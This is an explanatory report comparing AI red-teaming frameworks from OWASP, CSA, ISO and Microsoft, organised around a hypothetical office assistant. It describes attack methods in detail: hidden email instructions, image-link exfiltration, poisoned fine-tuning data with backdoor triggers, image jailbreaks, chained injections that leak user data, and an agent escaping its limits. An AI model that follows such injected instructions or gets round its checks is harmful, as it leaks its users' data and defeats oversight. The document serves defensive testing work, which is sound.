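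NIST itself distinguishes risks of a model or system, risks of an application or implementation (meaning a specific use), and risks of an ecosystem, which extend beyond any one organisation. OWASP's summary includes infrastructure, which is not on NIST's list, and leaves out the application. For the hypothetical office assistant, the rented model's tendency to invent facts is a model-level risk, and using the model to summarise invoices adds an application-level risk. NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes about the same people.

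A company can't measure a monoculture by testing its own system, and none of OWASP's four phases includes such a measurement. NIST presents the levels as one way in which risks vary. It lets organisations choose how to measure those risks and doesn't ask for a red-team exercise at every level. NIST also says that risks vary by how long a harm takes to appear, which OWASP's summary omits. A two-week exercise could catch a leaked file but not a slow loss of public trust.

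OWASP advises companies to start red teaming with the applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. In its announcement of the guide, OWASP (2025) suggested that a company with a public chatbot focus on prompt injection and that one with valuable intellectual property focus on data leaks.

### The four phases

| Phase | Target | Typical tests | Findings that the other phases would probably miss |
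| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained model on its own, and how its developers made it | Jailbreaks, bias, recovery of training data, copying of the model | Weaknesses that guardrails conceal in one application but that another would inherit |
| Implementation | The system prompt, guardrails and document search around the model | Getting past filters, planting documents, misusing tools | A filter that works in English but not in another language |
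| System | The other software, the hosting and the supply chain | Running code through model output, finding outdated packages, exhausting resources | Conventional flaws that have nothing to do with language |
| Runtime | The system in use by people and other agents | Excessive trust in outputs, conflicts between AI components, gaps in monitoring | Business processes that fail although the software works as designed |

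The targets and tests come from the guide. The last column is inferred from the guide's checklists, because OWASP doesn't compare the phases this way.

In the model phase, testers query the model without the application around it. This matters because a refusal in the finished product could come from the model's training or from a guardrail. If it comes only from the guardrail, the model will not refuse an attacker who gets past it. The checklist for this phase has eight groups of tasks. Some concern secrets, such as the model's parameters and training data, and others concern what the model will write, including hate speech and code for cyberattacks. A company that rents its model may not be able to isolate it completely, because the supplier's own filters may stay on.

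In its overview of the phases, OWASP's guide lists five deliverables, all for the model phase: a report on weaknesses in the development process, an assessment of resistance to attacks, an evaluation of the defences trained into the model, an assessment of the risk of the model being exploited, and an analysis of ethics and bias. An appendix adds deliverables for the agent tasks in the runtime phase, such as logs of failed controls and recommendations for improving them. The guide lists none specifically for the implementation and system phases.

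The implementation phase tests what the developer put around the model. For the office assistant, testers would check whether the guardrail on outgoing messages still detects a contract after the assistant has translated or paraphrased it. They would also spread an attack over several messages, each harmless alone. Document search needs its own tests, because it can return a confidential file to an employee who has no right to open it. Even a perfectly safe model wouldn't prevent this, because it would summarise the file as asked.

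In the system phase, testers examine the components other than the model. They check whether other software runs code the model has written, whether an outsider can run up the company's bill with expensive requests, and whether backups and rollbacks work. Attack C, the malformed file that exploits an old software library, belongs in this phase because the checklist includes library versions. Much of this is ordinary penetration testing, and a company may already employ people who can do it.

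OWASP's more recent description of the field could lead a team to skip that work. According to OWASP's introductory web page, *AI Red Teaming*, an AI red teamer doesn't run a port scan (a search for network services an attacker could reach). The page covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, excessive agency, data extraction and attacks that spread between agents. These tests are useful, but a team that ran only these would miss attack C. The 2025 guide is a better basis for a plan because its system phase explicitly includes standard red teaming of the software and servers.

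The runtime phase concerns people and business processes. Testers check whether staff accept outputs they should question, what happens when two models disagree, and whether a person can take over when the AI fails. They also check whether the logs connect each action to the input that caused it. For agents, OWASP adds twelve categories of tasks, which it expands in its later testing publications.

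Attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, shows why this phase is useful. Even if testers never find the backdoor, they can give the finance department a summary that falsely lists a payment as already approved, and see whether anyone checks before paying. If nobody does, the company has found a serious weakness. Requiring a second approval for payments would address it and also protect against accidental model errors.

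Runtime tests should also cover the people who defend the system. OWASP treats an injection attempt that sets off no alert as an important finding in itself, so testers could have something serious to report even when every attack fails.

### Prompt injection in every phase, poisoning in at least two

OWASP's guide lists prompt injection under one risk heading but tests for it in all four phases. The model checklist includes injection methods, the implementation checklist covers manipulating the context and evading filters, and the system checklist covers evading prompt firewalls. The runtime checklist adds injection through human operators, in which an attacker gets an employee to pass on the injected text.

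For attack A, the email with hidden instructions, the phases lead to different questions:

- In the model phase, does the model follow instructions that appear inside a document?
- In the implementation phase, does a filter detect the hidden text, and does the outgoing guardrail stop the contract?
- In the system phase, does the mail software let the assistant write to any address in the world?
- In the runtime phase, does the employee or the security team notice that a message went out?

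A report that records only a pass for prompt injection doesn't show whether the model resisted the attack or another control blocked it. If the model followed the injected instructions every time and a limit on recipients stopped the email, the company is safe from this theft only as long as nobody relaxes the limit.

The guide's overview puts poisoning of training data pipelines in the model phase and poisoning of the documents the system looks up in the implementation phase. This division is sensible because the repairs differ. A company can delete a planted document, but it may need a new model if its training data was poisoned.

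The checklists don't follow the division closely. The implementation checklist includes poisoned document stores, in line with the overview, but the model checklist contains no test for poisoned training data or backdoor triggers. The nearest item, the integrity of data pipelines, is in the system checklist. One of the agent categories in the runtime phase combines poisoned training data with poisoned documents. A team using only the model checklist could complete it without examining the contractor's examples.

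### A leak through an image link

OWASP uses what it calls the "Image Markdown Vulnerability" to explain why testing in phases is worthwhile. Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, and many chat windows convert it into headings, links and pictures. To display a picture, the window requests it from the web address in the link. If an attacker's hidden instructions get the model to write an image link with private data in the address, the window sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the picture, without the user clicking on anything.

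OWASP recommends two fixes, output control at the model level and sanitising web addresses at the system level. The rest of this table applies its checklists to the same leak:

| Phase | What to test | Fix that belongs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether planted instructions can make the model write a link that contains private data | Training or instructions that make such links less likely |
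| Implementation | Whether an output filter removes the link, and whether document search supplied data that the user had no right to see | A filter for suspicious links, and tighter search permissions |
| System | Whether the chat window requests pictures from any address | A list of approved addresses, or no outside pictures at all |
| Runtime | Whether anyone notices an unusual request, and can find the text that caused it | Alerts, and logs that record the source of each output |

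The system-level fix is the most dependable because nothing has to recognise the attack. A chat window that never contacts unapproved addresses is safe from this leak however the attacker words the instructions. Testers should still check the approved addresses, since a site that forwards requests elsewhere could reopen the leak. The fix also doesn't block other routes, so an assistant that can send email could still leak a contract that way.

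OWASP uses the example to distinguish theoretical risks from operational ones. Suppose the model writes the dangerous link in 30 of 100 attempts and the chat window blocks every request. The attack success rate is then 30% for the model and zero for the product. Both figures are worth reporting because customers are protected today, but they may not be if the same model is used behind a different chat window.

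The guide gives a similar example about personal data. If testers can extract it from a model, one team can retrain the model while another improves the filter that detects personal data in the model's output. Retraining may take much longer, so the filter protects users in the meantime.

### The order of testing

The phases run from the inside of the system outwards. OWASP ties them to the life cycle because each part of a system becomes available for testing at a different time, and it doesn't expect a team to carry them out together or in strict sequence. A company acquiring a model can check where it came from, scan the files for malware and try to get around the safety training. During experiments and further training, the company can look for tampered data and flaws in the development software. Once the system is answering real requests, testers can attack the whole product, including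 its servers and controls.

The company behind the office assistant would test the rented model before signing the contract and inspect the contractor's examples before fine-tuning. It would then repeat the model tests, because fine-tuning produces a different model. OWASP also recommends testing after every fix and checking response quality at least weekly. Changes to the rest of the system can alter the results even if the model stays the same. The guide cites a master's thesis in which adding document search made a system more factual but less emotionally intelligent.

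Results from the model phase can save work later. OWASP suggests reusing successful attacks as test cases for the rest of the system, checking whether each weakness also appears in the finished product, and concentrating on the weaknesses that posed the highest risk in the model. Early tests are also well suited to automation, because most available tools work on a standalone model or a web interface. OWASP warns against relying too heavily on the scores, because tools sometimes mislabel results, a model that passes one set of tests may fail another, and a failure may mean only that the tests suited a different kind of model.

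A team that sets its priorities from model test results can miss flaws elsewhere in the system, a problem OWASP's guide only partly addresses. The Copilot exploits mostly relied on search permissions, which even a thorough test of the model would have given little reason to check. The guide does accept that some tests shouldn't depend on the model. For example, giving a content filter handwritten harmful text is often quicker than persuading a model to produce it. A team could extend this reasoning by reserving part of its time for flaws that model tests can't predict.

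### Repeated attempts and thresholds

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, OWASP tells testers to try each adversarial prompt several times and to set a threshold for success. In its example, testers flag a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it "succeeds in triggering an adversarial response after 15 attempts", which presumably means at least one success within 15 attempts.

Fifteen attempts are enough to find attacks that work often. If an attack succeeds one time in fifty and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success is

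1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26.

Testers would miss this attack about three times out of four and would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. Even an attack that works 18% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing on all 15 attempts. A clean result should therefore be reported with the number of attempts, so readers can judge how low a success rate the test could have detected.

For prompt injection, OWASP says a single success may be enough to indicate a vulnerability, and recommends more attempts to see whether the team can reproduce it. This is reasonable when one success does serious harm. If an assistant sends a confidential contract to a stranger in only one of 200 attempts, the contract has still leaked, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

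Thresholds are harder to set when the system also fails without an attacker. OWASP asks how testers can distinguish an attack's effect from the ordinary errors of a model that is right a little more than 90% of the time. One way is to run the same task with harmless inputs. Suppose the assistant misstates the price in 12 of 100 contracts when an attacker has added hidden text. If it also misstates the price in 10 of 100 without the text, the test provides little evidence that the attack works, but if it misstates none, the attack probably works.

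OWASP recommends two basic measures, the attack success rate and the detection rate (the share of adversarial inputs that the defences flag). It doesn't suggest acceptable values for either, but promises guidance on thresholds later.

### Overlapping phases and missing procedures

OWASP describes the guide as a list of techniques, not a set of full methodologies. For example, the checklist item "Testing cache poisoning techniques", under document search, doesn't list steps, specify the access required or define a pass. An experienced tester can supply these, but two teams could tick the same item after doing very different work, so their results wouldn't be comparable.

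The boundaries between phases are also loose. The implementation, system and runtime checklists all include access controls and limits on how many requests a user can make. The model checklist includes recovering the system prompt, although a model tested on its own has no application developer's prompt to recover. The system checklist puts tests of timing, power consumption and network traffic under a heading about escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). These are ways of learning secrets from a machine's behaviour, and most have little to do with escaping.

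On its web page for the guide, OWASP instead calls the system phase "infrastructure assessment", although the checklist mainly covers how the model's outputs interact with the rest of the system. When OWASP explains the image link, it uses only two levels, the model and the system, instead of four. The link filter could therefore belong to either the implementation phase or the system phase.

Some overlap is useful, because a control that works alone may fail in combination with others. But each team may assume another has tested the request limits. A company can avoid this by assigning each shared control to one named team and recording where in the system the test started. OWASP invited readers to point out redundant or missing sections when it released the guide.

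### The Red Teaming Manual

OWASP planned the guide as the start of a series that would include practical procedures, and the GenAI Red Teaming Manual is the next major step. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, announced on 1 July 2026 that the draft of version 1.0 was open for public comment. OWASP's page for the published manual, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), is dated 20 October. The home page of the project behind both publications, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, lists the manual first among its new releases and still lists the 2025 guide. Neither page describes the manual as a replacement for the guide.

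The manual has eight steps. The names below follow the published version, and the descriptions are based on NeuralTrust's account of the draft:

| Step | What the team does |
| --- | --- |
| Planning | Sets objectives, assembles the necessary skills and agrees on rules for the exercise |
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target, for instance by inferring the model family from the way it refuses requests |
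| Attack surface mapping | Finds every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and matches known threats to those points |
| Exploitation | Carries out attacks such as injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and model extraction |
| Persistence | Checks whether an attack survives the end of a chat, and whether the attacker can gain further powers |
| Impact assessment | Establishes which data was exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is |
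| Reporting | Scores the results so that others can reproduce them, and explains them to executives, engineers and compliance staff |
| Remediation | Adds a way to detect each successful attack, and turns the attack into an automatic test for future versions |

The manual is closer to a procedure than the 2025 guide, which lists eleven activities, from setting the scope to retesting after a repair, but gives each only a line or so. The manual's last step is particularly useful because a repair can stop working when a supplier updates the model, and an automatic test would reveal this before customers found out. But an alert about a stolen contract may arrive after the contract has gone, so the company also needs to fix whatever allowed the theft.

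NeuralTrust names four metrics: attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k. Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Testers need both, because a filter that blocks every input has perfect recall but also blocks everything harmless. Pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it reflects the danger from an attacker who keeps trying better than the success rate of a single attempt does.

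The manual's eight steps are stages of an engagement, whereas the guide's phases are mostly parts of a system. A team could complete every step, from planning to remediation, on the model alone and learn nothing about the server. It could also use the steps to follow one attack through every layer. For the image link, the team would establish during reconnaissance that the chat window displays pictures, then identify during mapping where outside text enters. In the exploitation step, it would test whether the link leaks data, and in the persistence step, whether the instruction can stay in the assistant's memory and leak more in later chats.

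A team can complete the steps without covering all the layers, so the two publications work best together. The guide's phases fit most naturally into planning and mapping, when the team decides which parts to attack and from where. The report can then give a separate result for each part.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab*, a companion collection of practice systems and attack tools, includes a case where testing the parts separately could mislead. It recreates a flaw in LangChain, a software library for building LLM applications. A prompt injection makes the model produce specially structured data. The vulnerable version of the library unpacks this data unsafely, and the application leaks secrets from its server. Someone testing the model alone might see only odd but harmless text. A software scan could find the outdated library without showing that an outsider can exploit it by talking to the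 chatbot. In one exercise, OWASP attacks the practice system through the user's interface because this is more realistic than querying the model directly and also tests the system prompt and the application.

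## OWASP's AI Exchange and AI Testing Guide: threats and tests arranged by component

Two other OWASP projects are also organised by location. The AI Exchange sorts threats by where and when an attacker gets into a system, and the AI Testing Guide assigns each test case to one of four components. Both help a company identify who could stop a given attack, although some entries are in unexpected categories.

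### Three ways into a system

Rob van der Veer, who works on international standards for AI and security, founded the AI Exchange in 2022. It is a free website, now equivalent to 384 pages, that covers every kind of AI. Its authors update it continuously, so its headings change without a new edition. The entry on copying a model by querying it was called "model theft through use" in a snapshot from August 2025 and is now called "model exfiltration". A tester who cites an entry should add the date.

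OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* divides threats into three groups:

- Input threats come through use of the deployed model. The attacker gets text or other data into it and may study what comes out.
- Development-time threats arise while a company collects data and trains or acquires a model.
- Runtime conventional threats affect the running system by any other route, such as a break-in at the server that stores the model.

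The Exchange also records which asset an attack damages and how. The main attacks fit as follows:

| Attack | Way in | Name in the Exchange | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Input | Direct or indirect prompt injection | Integrity of the model's behaviour |
| Data poisoning | Development | Data poisoning of train/finetune data | Integrity of the model's behaviour |
| Tampering with a model before release | Development | Development-environment or supply-chain model poisoning | Integrity of the model's behaviour |
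| Tampering with a model in use | Running system | Runtime model poisoning | Integrity of the model's behaviour |
| Model extraction by querying | Input | Model exfiltration | Confidentiality of the model |
| Theft of the model's files | Development or running system | Direct development-time or runtime model leak | Confidentiality of the model |

Attack A on the office assistant is an input threat because the hidden text reaches the model as input, even though the attacker never opens the assistant. Attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, is a development threat. Attack C falls under "generic runtime security threats" in the Exchange's matrix, but the Exchange gives little detail on that category. It concentrates on assets specific to AI and leaves the rest to a company's existing security programme.

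### Why the Exchange divides poisoning by place

NIST distinguishes poisoning attacks mainly by their effect, and OWASP's Top 10 puts them all in one entry. The Exchange has a separate entry for each place where the tampering happens, although the results can look identical. If the office assistant wrongly reports that finance has approved a payment, the contractor may have added malicious examples, an intruder may have edited the weights on the training machine, the supplier may have delivered a model with a backdoor, or someone may have replaced the weights on the live server.

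The company needs a different defence in each case. For a live model, OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends ordinary protections such as access control, encryption and checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed. A checksum taken after fine-tuning would show if someone later replaced the weights, but it would not detect the effect of the contractor's examples.

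Development also has its own group because data scientists typically work in an environment outside regular application development, as OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* explains. A company's usual security controls may not cover that environment. Grouping threats by where they occur helps to settle who is responsible for defences too. A company that uses a ready-made model depends on its supplier for most development-time defences, while one that fine-tunes a hosted model shares responsibility for them with the supplier.

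The drawback is that nobody can choose the right entry until they know the cause. On the day the false payment report appears, staff can describe its effect in NIST's terms, but they may need weeks to find where the tampering happened.

The Exchange splits model theft in the same way. Query limits slow someone who copies a model by using it, but they do not stop an intruder who downloads the file. An intruder may not need the file, since response times or power consumption can reveal details of a running model. With a stolen copy, an attacker can practise prompt injections without triggering any alarm. Theft therefore matters even to a company whose model contains no trade secrets, unless the model is already public.

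The Exchange's threat categories are least distinct for retrieved documents. It defines "augmentation data manipulation" as a conventional attack on stored data that an application adds to prompts. But in its example, the attacker submits a support request containing an invented return policy, without breaking into any system. An agent saves a summary in a shared store, and other agents repeat the policy to customers. The Exchange's overview of RAG also lists poisoning of the document collection and indirect injection through a document, so a tester could justify any of three labels for such an attack.

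Sorting threats by component does draw attention to conventional weaknesses with unexpected consequences. For example, RAG systems store embeddings, which are numerical representations of their documents, and attackers who steal them may be able to recover the text. The OWASP AI Exchange cites research that recovered roughly 50–70% of the words from sentence embeddings and, in some tests, reconstructed 92% of short inputs exactly. A company might rate the theft as minor because the original documents remain encrypted elsewhere, but if attackers can reverse the embeddings, it should treat the documents as exposed.

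### The AI Testing Guide's numbered tests

OWASP released version 1.0 of the AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. It covers the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. It has individual test cases with identifiers, whereas the GenAI Red Teaming Guide has checklists for four phases. skills.cat's *OWASP AI Testing* lists 14 identifiers for the application, seven for the model and six for the infrastructure, and OWASP's repository has five for the data. These add up to 32, but skills.cat gives a total of 44.

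The table has one test from each group. The aims follow from the tests' titles, and the pass conditions were written for the office assistant and are not OWASP's wording.

| Component | Test | Aim | Pass condition for the office assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | AITG-APP-02, indirect prompt injection | Find out whether instructions in outside material can redirect the system | No planted email leads to a disclosure or action that the employee did not request |
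| Model | AITG-MOD-01, evasion attacks | Find out whether slight changes to an input cause a wrong result | Changes that leave an email's meaning intact do not alter how the model classifies it |
| Infrastructure | AITG-INF-06, development-time model theft | Find out whether someone can steal the model before release | Accounts that have no need for the fine-tuned weights cannot copy them |
| Data | AITG-DAT-01, training data exposure | Find out whether training data can leak | Marker strings planted in the fine-tuning examples never appear in the assistant's answers |

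Failing the data test is more informative than passing it. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* calls the appearance of such strings in the output definitive proof of a leak. If none appears, testers may not have used a prompt that would reveal one.

A pass condition for prompt injection also has to account for how severe the harm is. Under OWASP AI Exchange's test procedure, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. They may accept a successful attack if it triggers an alert and staff can respond in time, but they should not dismiss a severe result because it is rare. For attack A, the alert would have to come early enough for the email to be stopped before it was sent.

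The Exchange recommends sending these attacks through the system's own interface, so that the test includes the system's filters and the result applies to the whole product rather than the model alone.

OWASP's AI Testing Guide puts poisoned training data among the model tests (AITG-MOD-03) and fine-tuning poisoning among the infrastructure tests (AITG-INF-05). This is defensible, because the damage ends up in the model and attackers may get in through the training pipeline. But someone looking for poisoned data would naturally turn to the data tests, whose titles concern exposure, exfiltration, diversity, harmful content, and minimisation and consent. As with the GenAI Red Teaming Guide's phases, two teams could both miss the contractor's examples.

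### From a database server to a tampered model

The guide's users can plan their tests with Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which includes a map of an AI system's parts under the same four headings. Practical DevSecOps describes using SAIF to decide what to cover in a threat model, which is an analysis of who might attack a system and how. Testers mark the components their system has, consider what an attacker could do at each one, and choose the matching tests.

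The map is most useful for following damage from one component to another. Suppose the office assistant's fine-tuning examples are on a database server with an unpatched flaw. An outsider uses the flaw to gain write access to the database and adds examples like the contractor's. The assistant is unaffected until the company next fine-tunes the model, when the malicious examples change its weights. The new version later reports a false payment approval. The attack starts in the infrastructure, passes through the data into the model, and causes harm in the application.

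OWASP AI Exchange describes a similar chain, in which an attacker hacks into a training database and later sends inputs that exploit the model's corrupted behaviour. A penetration tester might find the database flaw but rate it as moderate because the database contains only old correspondence. A specialist testing the model might find nothing wrong without the trigger. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* therefore recommends that the two kinds of tester work together.

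Patching the server stops further tampering, but the company would still have to find out when the flaw became exploitable, compare the data with an older copy, and repair the model as it would after attack B.

### Twelve categories of tests for agents

Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a joint publication with the AI Exchange, appeared on 28 May 2025. The alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The guide is for experienced testers and has twelve categories:

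| Category | What testers look for |
| --- | --- |
| Authorization and control hijacking | Commands from unauthorised sources, and permissions that last too long |
| Checker-out-of-the-loop | Alerts that fail to reach whoever should intervene |
| Critical system interaction | Unsafe commands to machinery or essential digital systems |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Altered or ambiguous instructions that redirect the agent |
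| Hallucination exploitation | Invented facts that later steps accept as true |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Damage that spreads from one compromised agent |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Corrupted training data, outside sources or internal storage |
| Memory and context manipulation | Lost context, and leaks between sessions or applications |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Misplaced trust and weak communication between agents |
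| Resource and service exhaustion | Tasks that use up computing power, memory or paid services |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Tampered tools, libraries and outside services |
| Untraceability | Actions that investigators cannot trace to their source |

Most tests for authorization and control hijacking examine access controls and depend little on the model's judgement. Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, has testers send commands directly to the agent's control interface with forged credentials to see whether it carries them out. Testers also give the agent a task that needs temporary extra permissions, try to use those permissions for something unrelated, and check that the agent loses them when the task ends. A further test links several tasks together, because an agent may inherit a little access from each and end up with more than intended.

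Testers could give the office assistant access to one contract for one request, then ask it for a different contract. The document store should deny access to the second contract, whatever the model outputs. Testers would also try to alter the activity logs and check whether anyone notices, since undetected changes may leave a company with no way to discover misuse.

The "checker" in the second category is a person or program that should step in when an agent exceeds its limits. Huang's testers exceed a limit, measure how quickly the alert arrives, and judge whether it contains enough information to act on. They then delay the human response, cut the communication channel or disable a service the alert depends on. The system should pass the problem to someone else or fall back to a safe state. Testers also check that a person can take over and that the system records the intervention.

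Suppose the office assistant can write to up to five new addresses an hour without a supervisor's approval. The testers make it reach that limit while the alert service is down. If it keeps sending messages because no one has objected, the limit offers no protection during an outage. OWASP AI Exchange adds a test of the supervisors, because people who review requests carefully on a quiet day may approve almost anything when requests are urgent or very frequent.

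The guide is more practical than a list of threats, but testers still have to set many of the pass conditions. For example, Huang has them verify that a failsafe activates "promptly" but doesn't give a time. He also warns that some of the methods are emerging practices, not established standards. The guide leaves out weaknesses of a model in isolation and doesn't rank the risks.

### Stating the coverage in advance

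Many teams cannot test all twelve categories thoroughly. In its advice on agents, OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to define the minimum they will cover before they start, including which layers, to what depth and with how many test inputs. Because "coverage gaps are findings", they must afterwards report every threat category they did not test.

The Exchange uses four layers for agents: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. A coverage report for the office assistant might look like this, with invented results:

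| Layer | Plan | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 200 planted emails, ten attempts each | The model followed the hidden instructions in 6% of attempts |
| Tool execution | 50 forged requests to send mail, made without the model | The mail system blocked all 50 |
| Infrastructure | Library versions, stored passwords and log security | Finding: not tested, because the team ran out of time |
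| Communication between agents | None | Not applicable, because the system has one agent |

Without the third row, a manager could read the report as approval of the whole system and miss the gap that attack C would use. Setting the plan beforehand also makes it harder for a team to quietly drop a difficult layer.

The choice of testing software can create such gaps. PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source software for automating attacks on generative AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests the model's behaviour but has no native way to invoke tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. A team that used only PyRIT should therefore report the tool and infrastructure layers as untested.

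A single attack can succeed at one layer and fail at another. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes a jailbreak, which overcomes an agent's safety constraints, from an "agent escape", in which the agent acts outside its permitted boundary. In its example, an attacker persuades a coding agent, over eight turns, to list files it would have refused to list at the start. The jailbreak succeeds, but a restriction on which directories the agent can read prevents the escape.

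For RAG systems, the Exchange applies the rule to document sources, search settings and permission boundaries. One of its tests has an exact answer because it doesn't involve the model. Testers add a document that only group A may read, then run the same search as a member of the group and as an outsider. The member must receive at least one passage from the document, which shows that the search works. If the outsider receives any passage from it, the system fails, even if the model would not have used that passage.

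The Exchange includes this rule in its advice on agents and RAG but not in its general eight-step approach. It also sets no minimum, so a company could promise very little and deliver it in full, although readers would be able to see how little it had promised.

### The AI Exchange's part in formal standards

According to its *AI Exchange Charter*, the OWASP AI Exchange wants to drive standards rather than set one. Its main result so far is its contribution to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition on 14 October 2026. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

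IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the standard, counts at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what it is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex matches attacks to assets and life-cycle stages, much as the Exchange's matrix does. IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, which would be a serious gap for a company worried about people like the contractor in attack B.

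The OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to the standard and says it shaped the result. That is plausible, since van der Veer also works on the standard, but the page count doesn't show how much of the text the committee kept.

The Exchange has contributed another 70 pages to prEN 18282, a European cybersecurity standard meant to support the EU AI Act. The member states elected van der Veer as its co-editor. In late 2026 the Exchange still describes prEN 18282 as a draft, so the European requirements may change, but companies can already work from the published ISO/IEC standard.

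## Microsoft's red teaming of 100 products: testing whole systems

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues published eight lessons from this work. They argue that testers should attack the whole system because such attacks often work better in practice than attacks on the model alone.

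SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three-quarters were therefore systems built around a model.

### Describing an attack in five parts

The team describes each attack by the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Two of the paper's cases look like this:

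| Part | Video application | Vision language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process video | A model that takes an image and text and produces text |
| Actor | A malicious user | A malicious user |
| Tactics and techniques | Reconnaissance by Active Scanning (T1595); Initial Access by Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190); Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | ML Model Access through the model's programming interface (AML.T0040); Defense Evasion by LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
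| Weakness | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | Unauthorised privilege escalation | Illegal content |

The weakness is the most useful part of Microsoft's scheme for testing by layer, because it identifies what the product team needs to repair. NIST's five axes have no equivalent, and an ATLAS technique describes the attacker's action rather than the flaw in the system. Microsoft's scheme doesn't name the layer, but a reader can usually infer it from the weakness. One attack may exploit several weaknesses. In attack A on the office assistant, for example, the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, and the mail tool will send messages to any address.

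Bullwinkel and colleagues plan an operation by starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A team that started from "a contract leaves the company" could find both the hidden instructions of attack A and the outdated library of attack C, but would probably find only the hidden instructions if it started from "prompt injection".

### An outdated video component and a weak model

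The video application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg with a known flaw that allowed server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to send a request for them. The request comes from inside the network, so it may reach machines that the outsider can't contact directly.

The testers first scanned the services the application used. They then made a malicious file in the m3u8 format, which normally holds a playlist of video segments, sent it to the service, and checked the responses for details of internal resources. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain further privileges.

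Updating FFmpeg removed the known flaw, and isolating it from the network limited what an attacker could do with any later flaw. The attack didn't depend on the model's output, so testers could have sent the model thousands of prompts without finding the flaw.

In the other case, the model itself failed. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when testers placed the malicious instructions on an image. The obvious fix is safety training that covers images as well as text. A developer could also filter uploaded images, but that would protect only one application and leave the weakness in every other product built on the model.

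The team labelled this kind of failure inconsistently. It tagged the image attack as prompt injection, but used ATLAS's separate jailbreak tag (AML.T0054) when a prompt written by testers got a language model to help with a scam. Both attacks got around safety training, and the paper gives almost the same weakness for each.

### Simple attacks and attacks on whole systems

Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which use a model's parameters to calculate how to change an input to get the output the attacker wants. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well, and sometimes better.

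Microsoft's paper cites an outside study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled an AI phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping pictures and stretching logos. The image attack on the vision model was similarly crude.

In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined several handwritten attacks. Prompts in a less widely used language revealed the application's internal functions. Instructions planted through indirect prompt injection then made the model write a script that called those functions. The script sent out private user data, which was possible only because the system ran it.

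The paper claims that simple attacks rival sophisticated ones and that attacks on systems work better than attacks on models. These claims need separate evidence. The image attack supports only the first, because it was a simple attack on a model alone. The chain of injections shows that a system-level attack can succeed, but the paper doesn't compare its success rate or cost with those of a model-level attack on the same product.

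The paper's practical argument is stronger, because attackers have little reason to use a difficult method while an easier one works. Its advice to test filters and databases along with the model follows the same reasoning as OWASP's four phases.

### Harms that benchmarks miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures only harms that someone has already defined. In the scam case, the testers connected the jailbroken model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating a system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A benchmark that scored the model's written answers would not have covered this combination. The paper reports no trial on real people, so the case does not show how many people the system would fool.

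The harm also depends on what a company uses the model for. The same LLM could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and an invented detail matters much more in a patient's summary.

Knowing a model's abilities can still save testers time. Larger models can often read text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and numbers, but smaller ones may not be able to. Testers have little reason to try encoded attacks on a model that can't decode them.

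### Old weaknesses and new ones

The paper warns that discussions of AI security often overlook ordinary flaws, such as outdated components and passwords left in source code. It cites outside researchers who found that an eavesdropper could use token lengths to reconstruct encrypted responses from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The leak came from the way the services transmitted their answers, so retraining the models would not have fixed it.

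Among the new weaknesses, the paper emphasises indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls XPIA. The red team has used it in several operations to change a model's behaviour and steal private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such weaknesses are typically model-level, but expect better defences to combine changes to the model with system controls. Like NIST, they advise developers to assume that a model can produce any output once it has read untrusted input. They add that the model may also reveal any private information in the input.

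### Five selected cases from one company

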